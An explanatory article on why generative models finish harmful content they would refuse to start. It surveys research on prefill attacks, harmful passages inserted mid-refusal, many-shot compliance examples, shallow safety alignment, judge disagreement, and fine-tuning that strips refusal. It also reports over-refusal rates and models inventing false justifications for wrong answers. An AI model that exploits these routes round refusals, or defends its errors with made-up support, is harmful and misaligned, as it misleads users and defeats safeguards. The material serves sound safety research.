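# Why generative models finish harmful content they would refuse to start

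## How models continue text and how they are taught to refuse

A generative model is a program trained on a large body of text, images or video to produce more material of the same kind. Companies that offer these models to the public also train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. This learned behavior is usually called refusal. Refusal comes from the model itself, whereas a filter block comes from a separate program that inspects the text going in or out and stops it.

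A model may decline a request when a user asks outright, then answer the same request once someone else has written the first words of the answer. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, measured this across 50 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had one of the highest refusal rates when the researchers simply asked. When they supplied the start of the answer and allowed five tries, it gave substantial harmful help on more than 90% of 179 requests. Some models also give harmful answers without a supplied opening if asked repeatedly. DeepSeek-R1 did so for 83% of the requests when the researchers asked 115 times.

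### One token at a time

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | request, answer so far)

The vertical bar means "given". The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the answer, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds.

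Prefilling means fixing the first words of the model's answer so that it generates the rest from there. Each new token depends on the fixed words just as it would on words the model had generated. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of starting its answer with a refusal. Prefilling makes that probability irrelevant, because the model no longer generates the first word. The model can still switch to a refusal after the opening, but the probability of that can be far lower, since in most of the writing a model learns from, a person who has agreed to explain something goes on to explain it.

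The coherence drive, or continuity prior, is a model's learned tendency to produce what fits the material already present. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a formal version for text, called autoregressive consistency, in which the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the response's next token once it is past some point in that response. Real models show a weaker form. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off well short of 1.

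The formula does not record where the "answer so far" came from. The model receives one string of tokens, with markers for the user's turn and the assistant's turn, and processes any text in the assistant's turn as it would its own earlier output. If the words someone else inserted are the same ones the model would have generated, the calculation and its result are the same.

Usually the words are not the same, though, and the mismatch leaves a statistical trace. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for this trace in two versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a base model trained only to predict text and a version trained further as an assistant. They gave both versions answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the assistant version and some by four other models. They then measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens and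 high when the probability is spread out. The base model had nearly the same entropy on all the texts, while the assistant version had clearly lower entropy on its own. Across other assistant models, the effect was roughly absent at 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

Some models can also report the mismatch when asked. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the turns of Claude Opus 4.5 that argued against its usual choice on trivial questions, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. Asked afterwards whether any of its words had come from outside, the model flagged 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, with no false positives. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. The input format does not distinguish inserted text from the model's own,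 but it is only roughly true that current large models cannot tell them apart. Detecting an insertion also did not reliably change how the model continued. When the inserted text was the start of the answer proper, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged it and still went along with it in 28% of trials.

Developers had good reasons to want prefilling, which Anthropic's documentation recommended for skipping preambles, keeping a character consistent in role-play and forcing an output format such as JSON, a notation that other programs can read. If a developer starts the answer with an opening bracket, the model will very probably continue with data rather than an introduction. Both useful and harmful prefills work because the model continues from the text already in its answer. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from newer models.

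### What is in place and what the model supplies

Prefilling is one of four ways a model may finish content it would refuse to start. The model is given the request and the opening of its own answer, often just a few words, and writes the rest.

Continuation is broader and covers any case in which a model extends an existing text, whoever wrote it, such as a story, a document, or an answer already several paragraphs long. The harmful part does not have to come at the beginning. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage placed well inside a refusal could be enough to make the rest of the answer harmful.

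In-context momentum acts before the model has begun its answer. The context already contains a series of examples, turns or actions of one kind, and the model supplies the next. The strength of the effect varies a lot between models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put twenty examples of compliance before each of 50 harmful requests, and a judge scored each answer against a written rubric. The share of answers rated harmful rose from 24% to 44% on Vicuna-7B and from 0 to 2% on Qwen3-8B, and stayed at 0 on Llama 2-7B.

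Video interpolation means generating the frames between a given beginning and end. A model given a picture of a whole vase and one of the same vase in pieces has to generate the frames in which it breaks. In a harmful case, both pictures may look acceptable while the event between them does not. Most video models do not generate frames by predicting one token after another, so the similarity to the text cases needs a separate argument.

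### Adding refusal to a base model

A base model has not been trained to refuse. Given the first half of a fraudulent letter, it is likely to produce a plausible second half. Developers then train it to refuse, usually in two stages.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open models of that year, describes both supervised and preference training for safety. In the supervised stage, hired annotators wrote prompts that they thought might draw out unsafe behaviour, then wrote a safe answer to each. Training on such a pair raises the probability of each token of the safe answer, given the prompt and the safe answer up to that token. After a few thousand examples, the model generalised well enough for Meta to move to preference training. Annotators compared several answers to the same risky prompt and chose the safest. Meta used these choices to train a reward model that scores answers for safety,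 then tuned the chat model towards high scores. In one example from the report, an early version wrote a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars when asked, while a later version declined and explained why.

Direct preference optimisation, now a common shortcut, skips the reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was before this stage. Safety training is a small part of the whole. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the open recipe of the Olmo 3 models, which uses 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs on all subjects. One safety dataset contributes 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

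In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) applied the two stages to several small open models that had already received ordinary chat training. They tested the models on harmful requests in 60 languages and on harmless requests built from the same sentence patterns. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered unsafely, then the percentage of harmless requests it declined (over-refusal).

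| Model | Before | After refusal examples | After preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 / 10.3 | 3.0 / 13.4 | 1.4 / 6.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 / 2.7 | 4.3 / 28.4 | 2.9 / 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 14.1 | 2.0 / 5.3 |

Supervised training on refusals sharply reduced unsafe answers but made all three models more likely to refuse harmless questions. Preference training then reversed much of that increase in over-refusal, except in Olmo. The measured over-refusal rates are probably too high, because human raters agreed that prompts labeled harmless were harmless only 65% of the time. Llama 2's developers had found the same trade-off earlier. Their model sometimes refused safe prompts that contained alarming words, and their test set for this included a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

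In a supervised refusal example, the answer is safe from its first word, so the model is trained to continue a refusal but never to abandon a harmful answer that has already begun. Preference training does include harmful text, since the rejected answer is often harmful, but it only makes that answer less probable and gives no example of breaking off halfway. The usual tests would not detect this gap because, like Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts, they are single requests with none of the answer already written. Some researchers conclude that the result is shallow alignment, a change mainly in the first few tokens of the answer.

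### Refusing at the start and stopping midway

Suppose a model has begun a harmful answer that would run to ten sentences, and before each sentence it has a 5% chance of stopping. The probability that it finishes the answer is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and on average it writes between seven and eight sentences. If the chance of stopping is 50%, the probability of finishing falls to 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, and the average falls to about one sentence.

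Suppose that both models decline 99% of harmful requests when a user asks outright. In an ordinary test, the 5% model would give a complete harmful answer about 0.6% of the time, and the 50% model about 0.001%. A few hundred test requests would rarely be enough to tell them apart. When someone supplies the opening of the answer, the rates rise to 60% and 0.1%. A good score on plain requests is therefore very weak evidence of how a model will behave after the first sentence.

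The constant rate is a simplification. A real model's chance of stopping might fall as harmful text accumulates, or rise when the content becomes more explicit, and experiments are needed to find out which happens.

The failure rate in this example also depends on the scoring rule. The 50% model writes at least one harmful sentence half the time but almost never finishes, so its failure rate is 50% if a single harmful sentence counts as a failure and 0.1% if only finishing does.

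### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains harmful output, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is usually a program, and different programs check for different things. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) explains that early studies searched for stock refusal phrases at the start of the answer and counted the attack as a success if they found none. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but an answer can lack a refusal phrase and still contain nothing useful. For prefilled answers, the check is close to meaningless if it includes the opening, since the attacker chose those words. Trained classifiers check whether the text is harmful, but text can be harmful without answering the request. Later judges are often language models that follow a written rubric.

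Scoring methods can disagree widely about how often an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, including one that translated requests into less common languages. That attack had the highest success rate of the eight when scored by phrase matching (96.0%) and the lowest when scored by a rubric judge (2.7%). They read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

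The choice of judge also affects measured success rates for other attacks. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges, ranging from phrase matching to language models with written criteria, to the same 1,040 responses from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The resulting success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on most responses, nearly all of them failures. They split on 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had marked as successes, so the judges were least reliable on harmful responses. They also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, though the human labels showed little difference between the two. A single author assigned those labels, which are a reference point more than a ground truth. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

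The judge's results also depend on whether it sees the original harmful request or the attacker's reworded version. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, reports that this choice changed the success rate one widely used classifier gave a fixed set of outputs by 71 to 87 percentage points. The test requests can also be flawed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that some collections of "harmful" prompts include harmless ones, so a model loses marks for answering them.

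The chance of getting a harmful answer also rises with the number of tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, ninety attempts give about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, without any attack. The rubric judge found no harmful answers when each request was sampled once, but found at least one for half of the requests when each was sampled 100 times. Refusal at the start is therefore also a matter of probability, so Struppek and colleagues were right to give their plain requests as many tries as their prefilled ones.

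Researchers have mostly counted an attack as successful when the model begins a harmful answer and then stops. Struppek and colleagues did so when a model wrote out harmful detail in its reasoning but declined in its final answer. This makes sense if the concern is what a user can read, but it means a published success rate can hide a fair number of cases where the model stopped partway.

### First demonstrations and a first explanation

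*Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) gave the clearest early demonstration, using "priming" to mean prefilling. The team tried 485 harmful requests on open chat models. When asked outright, Llama-2 7B gave no harmful answers according to Llama Guard, an automated classifier. When the answer was already begun, Llama Guard classified 66% of the outputs as harmful, while one author, labelling the same outputs by hand, counted 91%. Llama Guard was too lenient, apparently because apologetic phrases in a response outweighed the harmful content around them. The hand count also included answers that gave some harmful content before the model began refusing. Vega and colleagues noted that successful attacks sometimes produced only very general or possibly incorrect information, so the 91% figure measures how often the model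 complied, not how useful its answers were.

An explanation was already in print by then. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails partly through competing objectives. A chat model has learned to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can arrange matters so that safety loses to the other two. Their example was an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable phrase. The instruction is harmless in itself, so training to follow instructions favours obeying it. After such a phrase a refusal would be very unusual in ordinary text, so what the model learned in pretraining favours going on. (They proposed a second cause as well, that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining does.)

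Wei and colleagues tested whether the phrase itself mattered by replacing it with a plain greeting. On GPT-4, over 32 harmful requests that they labelled by hand, the share of on-topic answers fell from 22% to 6%, compared with 3% with no attack. The sample was small, and the drop was from about seven requests to two. Neither version worked on Claude v1.3. Their argument relies more on how developers train these models. The tuning method used for GPT-4's predecessors penalised the model for departing from the base model's predictions, so safety training conflicted with text prediction even during the training itself. They expected that no amount of scale would remove this conflict. All the models they tested were closed, and they acknowledged that they could confirm their account only indirectly.

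## The case that one drive for consistency explains every form

Wei and colleagues treated text prediction as one of several objectives that can outweigh safety. Lyu and colleagues give it a larger role, arguing that one property of next-token prediction explains both why safety training mainly changes the start of an answer and why an answer can turn harmful at any later point. Extended fully, the argument implies that a supplied opening, a half-written document and a run of earlier examples all trigger the same mechanism.

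### The definition

The property is autoregressive consistency. Its exact definition takes a collection of texts and any margin ε above zero, however small. A model has autoregressive consistency on the collection if every text in it has some position t_c beyond which

p(actual next token | text so far) > 1 − ε

With ε at 0.05, the model has to give the actual next token a probability above 95% at every position after t_c. Program code comes close to this, because once a good part of a program is written, the rules of the language and the program's purpose leave few choices. Lyu and colleagues assume that the texts developers use in safety training are just as predictable, so that given a harmful request and the first several tokens of either a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model can predict every token that follows with near certainty.

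Read strictly, the definition is easy to satisfy, because every answer ends and t_c could always lie past the last token. The argument is persuasive only if t_c comes early.

### Why training would mostly change the first tokens

A model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. Supervised training penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. How hard training pushes on a logit depends on the gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes with that logit. For the correct token's logit, the gradient is p − 1, so the push has size 1 − p.

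Suppose a base model receives a harmful request and gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02. The push on that token is 0.98. Later in the same refusal, the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.95, so the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as large. The model has little left to learn at that point because, although it rarely starts refusals, it already continues them well.

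Direct preference optimisation makes the refusal's tokens more likely and the harmful answer's tokens less likely. The update for each token is again scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the later part of a harmful answer is predictable, p is close to 1 for its tokens, so training initially does little to make them less likely.

All positions share the same parameters, so a training update aimed at the first token could still disturb the later ones. Lyu and colleagues answer that when one token has nearly all the probability, a small change in the logits barely alters that probability. Adding 0.1 to the correct token's logit raises a probability of 0.5 to about 0.525, but raises 0.95 only to about 0.955. Per unit of a small parameter change, the next-token probabilities at a late position change by at most about C√(2ε), where C limits how fast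 the logits change with the parameters.

The theorem extends this to many training steps by induction. Each update leaves the late tokens nearly certain, with a slightly larger ε, so the next update is nearly as weak there. After the last update, the late predictions are still within a set distance of the base model's. The proof assumes that training has also succeeded at the early positions. If it has, the model starts its answers with a refusal and then completes the refusal much as the base model would. It completes a harmful answer the same way once someone supplies enough of it.

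The induction limits the learning rate in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so the parameters can move only a fixed total distance. Lyu and colleagues don't estimate that distance for a real model. The limit probably matters most in preference training, because pushing a harmful token's probability p down from 0.95 increases 1 − p, which strengthens the push. But preference training also scales every push by a factor that shrinks as the model comes to favour the refusal. The first few tokens may produce most of that preference, so training could fade before the probabilities of later tokens have changed much.

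### When the later tokens are only half certain

Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probability in the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability levelled off at around 0.5.

A probability of 0.5 gives a push of 0.5, about half the 0.98 at the first token. The formal bound, √(2ε), equals 1 when ε is 0.5, and every possible next-token distribution meets that limit. The theorem therefore places no constraint on the models that Lyu and colleagues measured.

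The problem grows with the length of the refusal, because small gradients from each token can add up to a large one. In a refusal of 40 tokens with one uncertain token at the start and 39 at p = 0.95, the later pushes add up to 1.95, twice the push from the first token. If those 39 tokens were at p = 0.5 instead, the total would be 19.5. These totals are upper limits, since pushes from different positions partly cancel, but the bound in the proof still includes the number of late tokens as a factor.

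Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is already high for open-ended language, where many wordings work equally well, and they present the measurement as support for a softer version of the assumption. The reply seems right about coherence. If a base model gives "help" 0.5, "assist" 0.3 and "provide" 0.2 after "I can't", it is certain to refuse even though its probability is split among three verbs. But the theorem is about exact words, and training on "help" still pushes the model with a force of 0.5. That push mostly teaches the model which verb to use, which has no bearing on safety. So the reply supports the informal version of the explanation, but the theorem still applies only to an idealised model that is almost certain of each word.

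A different proof comes closer to supporting the informal version. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyses training that lowers a harm score averaged over the model's own answers, which is roughly what tuning against a reward model does in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Expected harm at a position is the average score of all the ways the model might finish from there. Young proves that the training signal at a position equals the covariance between expected harm and the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability. The signal is therefore zero if every possible next word leaves expected harm unchanged, however uncertain the choice of word is. In the example above, "help", "assist" and "provide" all lead to a refusal, so lowering the harm score doesn't favour any of them.

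Young's result depends on the start of an answer determining whether the answer is harmful. This happens only if the model reliably continues as it began, which is the coherence drive applied to refusing or complying. The proof therefore fits the single-cause view quite well, although it covers a different kind of training from the one Lyu and colleagues analyse. Because positions share parameters, safety training may still change the base model's predictions late in an answer, but Young makes the testable prediction that this change will not make the model more likely to return to a refusal after a harmful opening.

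Measurements of real models show that safety training changes predictions most at the start of an answer, though it also changes later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and safety-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, using a measure of distance between probability distributions that is zero when they match. The distance was about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 later on. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured the effective number of next tokens a model chooses among. That number typically falls as an answer goes on, which is consistent with a model settling into a course. Alignment training reduced it most at the beginning, in some cases from about 12 to 1.2, and the paper explains this as the training bringing out narrow paths the base model already had.

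Explanations other than consistency could also account for this. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference between preferred and rejected answers in the training data often lies in the early tokens. If the data differ mainly at the start, training will change mainly the start, whatever the gradients do at later tokens.

### A harmful turn inside a refusal

Lyu and colleagues' more striking evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't rely on the theorem. On a test set of 330 harmful requests, they inserted a short passage from a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. More than 75% of the time, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it each failed to go back to refusing. Longer passages generally worked better, though ten tokens could be enough.

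Lyu and colleagues scored responses by checking the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so the figure is best read as how often models did not resume refusing.

The position of a harmful passage made little difference to whether it succeeded. In a Llama-2-7B-Chat that had received further ordinary refusal training, 25-token passages succeeded 77% of the time inside a refusal and 75% of the time at the start of the answer. Mainly for this reason, Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth, meaning how far into an answer safety training still changes the model's behaviour, is not the whole problem. When the passage came inside a refusal, the model had already been refusing for many tokens. They add that training a model to recover from harmful openings leaves it much more exposed to passages placed later. In their view, the model lacks the ability to stop producing harmful content wherever it begins.

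The finding also complicates the idea of consistency. A model that stayed consistent with its whole answer, including a long refusal, would presumably return to refusing. If ten tokens can outweigh a much longer refusal, the tendency must give great weight to the most recent text. Lyu and colleagues do describe the tendency as local, so the experiment supports their informal idea. Their theorem does not cover this case, however, because their formal definition concerns texts from the training data, and a refusal with a harmful passage in the middle is not one of those.

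To bring other attacks under the same heading, Lyu and colleagues score any partly written answer by

log p(harmful continuation | answer so far) − log p(refusal | answer so far)

If a given harmful passage has probability 0.2 and a given refusal 0.002, the score, which is the natural log of their ratio, is about 4.6, and the model is more likely to produce the harmful passage. Prefilling produces a high score at the start of the answer, and inserting text later produces one further on. The forms also include attacks that change only the user's prompt, since these can raise the score before the answer begins.

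The claim that consistency explains every form is weakest for attacks that alter only the prompt, because there may be no harmful text for the answer to be consistent with. A high score for favouring harm is not evidence that consistency was responsible, since any successful attack leaves the model favouring harm, whatever the cause.

A more informative test is to edit what the model has already written and see whether its answer changes to match, in both directions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request and state its decision before replying. Overwriting that decision could make the reply either less safe or safer. Missing safety training might explain the less safe replies, but the safer ones are hard to explain without some tendency to stay consistent with the text already written.

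*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports contrary evidence. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct often began with a refusal and then produced harmful content, even though nobody had inserted text into its response. This happened on nine of the ten requests for which the model's initial preference for refusing was in a middle range. Ten requests is a very small sample, and the model had been deliberately damaged. Still, a model that begins a refusal evidently does not always continue it, and training can change what counts as a natural continuation.

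### Models that defend a wrong answer

If the pull toward consistency comes from text prediction in general, it should also appear where nobody has trained the model to refuse, such as in ordinary factual mistakes.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one step, such as whether a given number is prime. Both models nearly always put "yes" or "no" first, in 98% of ChatGPT's answers and 96% of GPT-4's. Having committed themselves, they went on to justify the answer, and when it was wrong they invented the support. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and offered 13 × 745 as its factors. (The product is 9685.)

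Zhang and colleagues then asked each model, in a new conversation, about the false claims from its explanations. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its claims as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. GPT-4 could tell, for instance, that 13 does not divide 9677. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain most of these claims. Zhang and colleagues, who call the effect snowballing, attribute it to training that favours continuations consistent with the text so far.

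The percentages should be read with caution because Zhang and colleagues were checking claims they already knew to be wrong, so a model biased toward answering "no" would have scored well. The questions were also designed to produce early mistakes. When the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, the average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. A model that has not yet given an answer has less to stay consistent with. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors, it could still reject the wrong claim when asked about it separately, but there were only 58 such errors.

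In a later study of longer texts, *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how much more likely a claim is to be unsupported when the claim before it was unsupported. This ratio rose with model size in the Qwen3 family, from 1.08 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 at 8 billion. Differences in topic difficulty would also make errors cluster, so Chakrabarti restricted the comparison to answers containing both supported and unsupported claims.

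Larger models made fewer unsupported claims even after an earlier one, but the ratio rose because they improved less in that situation. Over the same range, the chance of an unsupported claim fell from 74% to 29% after a supported claim. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives a fall from roughly 80% to 50% after an unsupported claim.

Chakrabarti also intervened in the passages between claims, using a stronger model to rule out continuations on which the two models disagreed unusually sharply, while holding their average disagreement fixed. This prevented 21 to 60% of second fabrications, depending on the model, which is reasonable evidence that something in those passages carries errors forward. But the stronger model also adds its own knowledge, so the intervention doesn't isolate the effect of the first mistake.

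The most useful comparison for the single-cause view keeps the mistake the same and changes whose it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the model's own answer or in the user's message and counted how often the model still reached the right result. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

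A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Tsui injected these errors, as an attacker would inject the opening of a response. When models made mistakes naturally, the test showed that they would have caught at least 4.3 to 10.8% of them from a user.

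The wrong statement was in the context both times and only its role changed, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference. In most of the text a chat model learns from, an answer rarely corrects itself, though a reply may well correct someone else's mistake. Tsui found that the typical example in five common chat training sets contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". Further training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples rich in corrections cut its blind spot by 76%, and models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot to begin with.

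Tsui's results, which involve no harmful content, support the idea that models have a general tendency to stay consistent with their own earlier text. They also suggest that generating one token at a time doesn't make this tendency inevitable, since all these models generate text that way and some correct themselves. That weakens the strongest version of the single-cause view and makes the training data part of the explanation.

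### What follows for the other forms

On this view, a model should continue harmful text whether the text has just begun or is far along. Tsui's comparison suggests that the model should be more likely to continue a passage in the assistant's turn than the same passage in a user's message. Every failure should also have a harmless counterpart, in which the model continues a mistaken calculation or an unwanted style just as it continues a harmful answer.

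In-context momentum is harder to explain this way, because the definition of autoregressive consistency covers only the tokens of the answer. Extended by analogy to earlier examples, the idea predicts that more examples will have more effect, and that models which continue a supplied opening will tend to follow examples too. Existing results count against a simple version of this. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to most requests when Vega and colleagues supplied the opening, but Nguyen and colleagues got none from it with twenty examples of compliance. A defender of the single cause can answer that, after the examples, the model still has to generate the first token itself, and that refusal training is strongest there. That is plausible, but it means that the strength of the drive alone will not predict which attacks work.

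If the forms share a cause, a model that learns to break off a harmful answer in one setting should also improve in the others, including settings absent from its training. If each form needs its own training examples, the forms may have little in common beyond how they are described. Weakening consistency in general would be a poor remedy, since the same tendency keeps ordinary answers on topic.

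The mathematics covers only token-by-token prediction, not video interpolation. The nearest equivalent in video would be a model whose predictions for the middle frames narrow as the first and last frames leave fewer ways to get from one to the other. Such a model should be more likely to generate a harmful event when those frames leave fewer alternatives to it, and the same should hold for the breaking vase.

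## The case that refusal was taught only at the start of an answer

The rival explanation is that developers trained the model to decline at the first word of an answer but gave it no examples in its training data of stopping later. In nearly every answer, such as a recipe or a proof, a model should continue what it has begun. On this view, once someone gets the model past the first word of a harmful answer, it keeps the answer coherent by continuing, as it would with any other.

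The idea comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens, enough to produce a basic refusal. Splitting the probability of a harmful answer in two shows why that can look like success:

p(harmful answer | request) = p(first token | request) × p(the rest | request, first token)

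Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. If that factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the model gives the harmful answer 0.09% of the time, and an ordinary safety test finds almost nothing. If someone sets the first token, the rate rises to 90%. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers were already exploiting this weakness. Their paper named it, measured it and connected it to several failures that researchers had treated separately, though they don't claim it explains all of them.

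### Five words that make a base model look safe

Most of the tests use HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judges whether the model complied. The safety-trained models usually began their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

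Qi and colleagues then supplied such openings to the base versions of both models, which had received no refusal training. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
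| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With no opening supplied, the safety-trained versions scored 0% and 2.1%. The five-word opening therefore gave the base models nearly all the safety that the full training achieved on this test. A base model has learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining rarely goes on to help. A developer therefore only needs to make a refusal likely at the start, and here the model's tendency to stay coherent favours safety because it continues the refusal.

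The base and chat models do not match perfectly. When an answer began with only "I cannot", the Llama base model still produced something harmful about one time in six, while the chat version never did. Safety training evidently also affects what follows those two words, although it may teach little more than how to finish the stock refusal.

### Where in the answer the predictions changed

The base-model result shows that a shortcut exists. To find out whether real safety training takes it, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of aligned and base models at each position of a harmful answer. They obtained the 330 answers from a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence at every token:

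D = Σ p_aligned(v) × log [p_aligned(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two options, refusing and complying. If the aligned model gives refusal a probability of 0.96 at the first token and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is about 2.7. If those probabilities are 0.55 and 0.50 at a later token, the divergence is about 0.005. In both the Llama pair and the Gemma pair, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than afterwards.

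Qi and colleagues point out that divergence doesn't show which model is safer, since two models can differ at the fiftieth token just because one punctuates differently. So they also tested behaviour by supplying the first k tokens of each harmful answer and letting the model finish. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful text in 42.1% of cases after 5 tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. The base model, which had no safety training, produced it in 68.6% of cases with no opening supplied. Most of the chat model's protection was therefore gone within five tokens, and after 20 its rate was not far below the base model's.

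Their explanation is that neither stage of training gives the model much practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. Annotators who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts helping with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on answers it generates itself, so what it practises depends on what it already does. If it refuses 999 times in 1,000, only about one of those answers opens harmfully, and training can reward a recovery only if the model happens to recover in that one. So the more reliably a model refuses at the start, the less practice it gets at stopping later. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Xuan Qi and colleagues, found the same bias towards early tokens in preference data.

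*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, concludes that the evidence fits shallow alignment in selected models and settings but does not establish that safety training leaves a model's deeper workings unchanged.

### Why a little fine-tuning undoes it

Shallow alignment would also explain why safety training is easy to remove. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

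They also recorded the loss (the penalty for poor prediction) at each token of the harmful answers. Before any updates, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. The chat model gave these openings low probability but predicted the rest of the answer fairly well once it had begun, so training only had to teach it to start a harmful answer. The largest gradients and the largest changes in prediction came at the same early tokens.

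If ordinary refusal depends on the first few tokens, protecting those tokens should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this by changing the fine-tuning objective so that each token's gradient carries a weight

w = 2 / (1 + e^(βd))

where d is how far the log-probability of the training token has risen above its value in the original aligned model. At the outset d is 0 and the weight is 1, as in normal training. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. Suppose training has raised a token's probability about sevenfold, so that d is 2. The weight is then 0.04 at the third token, where learning almost stops, and 0.90 at the thirtieth, where it continues nearly as before.

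After the same kind of harmful training, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this constraint and 88.9% without it. For Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The constraint also helped when the training data were harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama's rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while constrained fine-tuning kept it to 3.2% and produced summaries of almost the same quality. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was lower with the constraint, at 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

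This is good evidence about where ordinary refusal occurs in an answer. It is weaker evidence about the middle of an answer, because the test requests didn't include an opening for the model to continue. Someone who believes in the single drive would predict the same result, because a model that still begins by refusing will continue to refuse.

### Three reasons for a weak signal later on

Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to what the training examples contain. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026 version), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues instead examine how the training signal varies over the course of an answer. They call the result incomplete learning, meaning that safety training begins to change the whole answer but the signal runs out before the change is complete.

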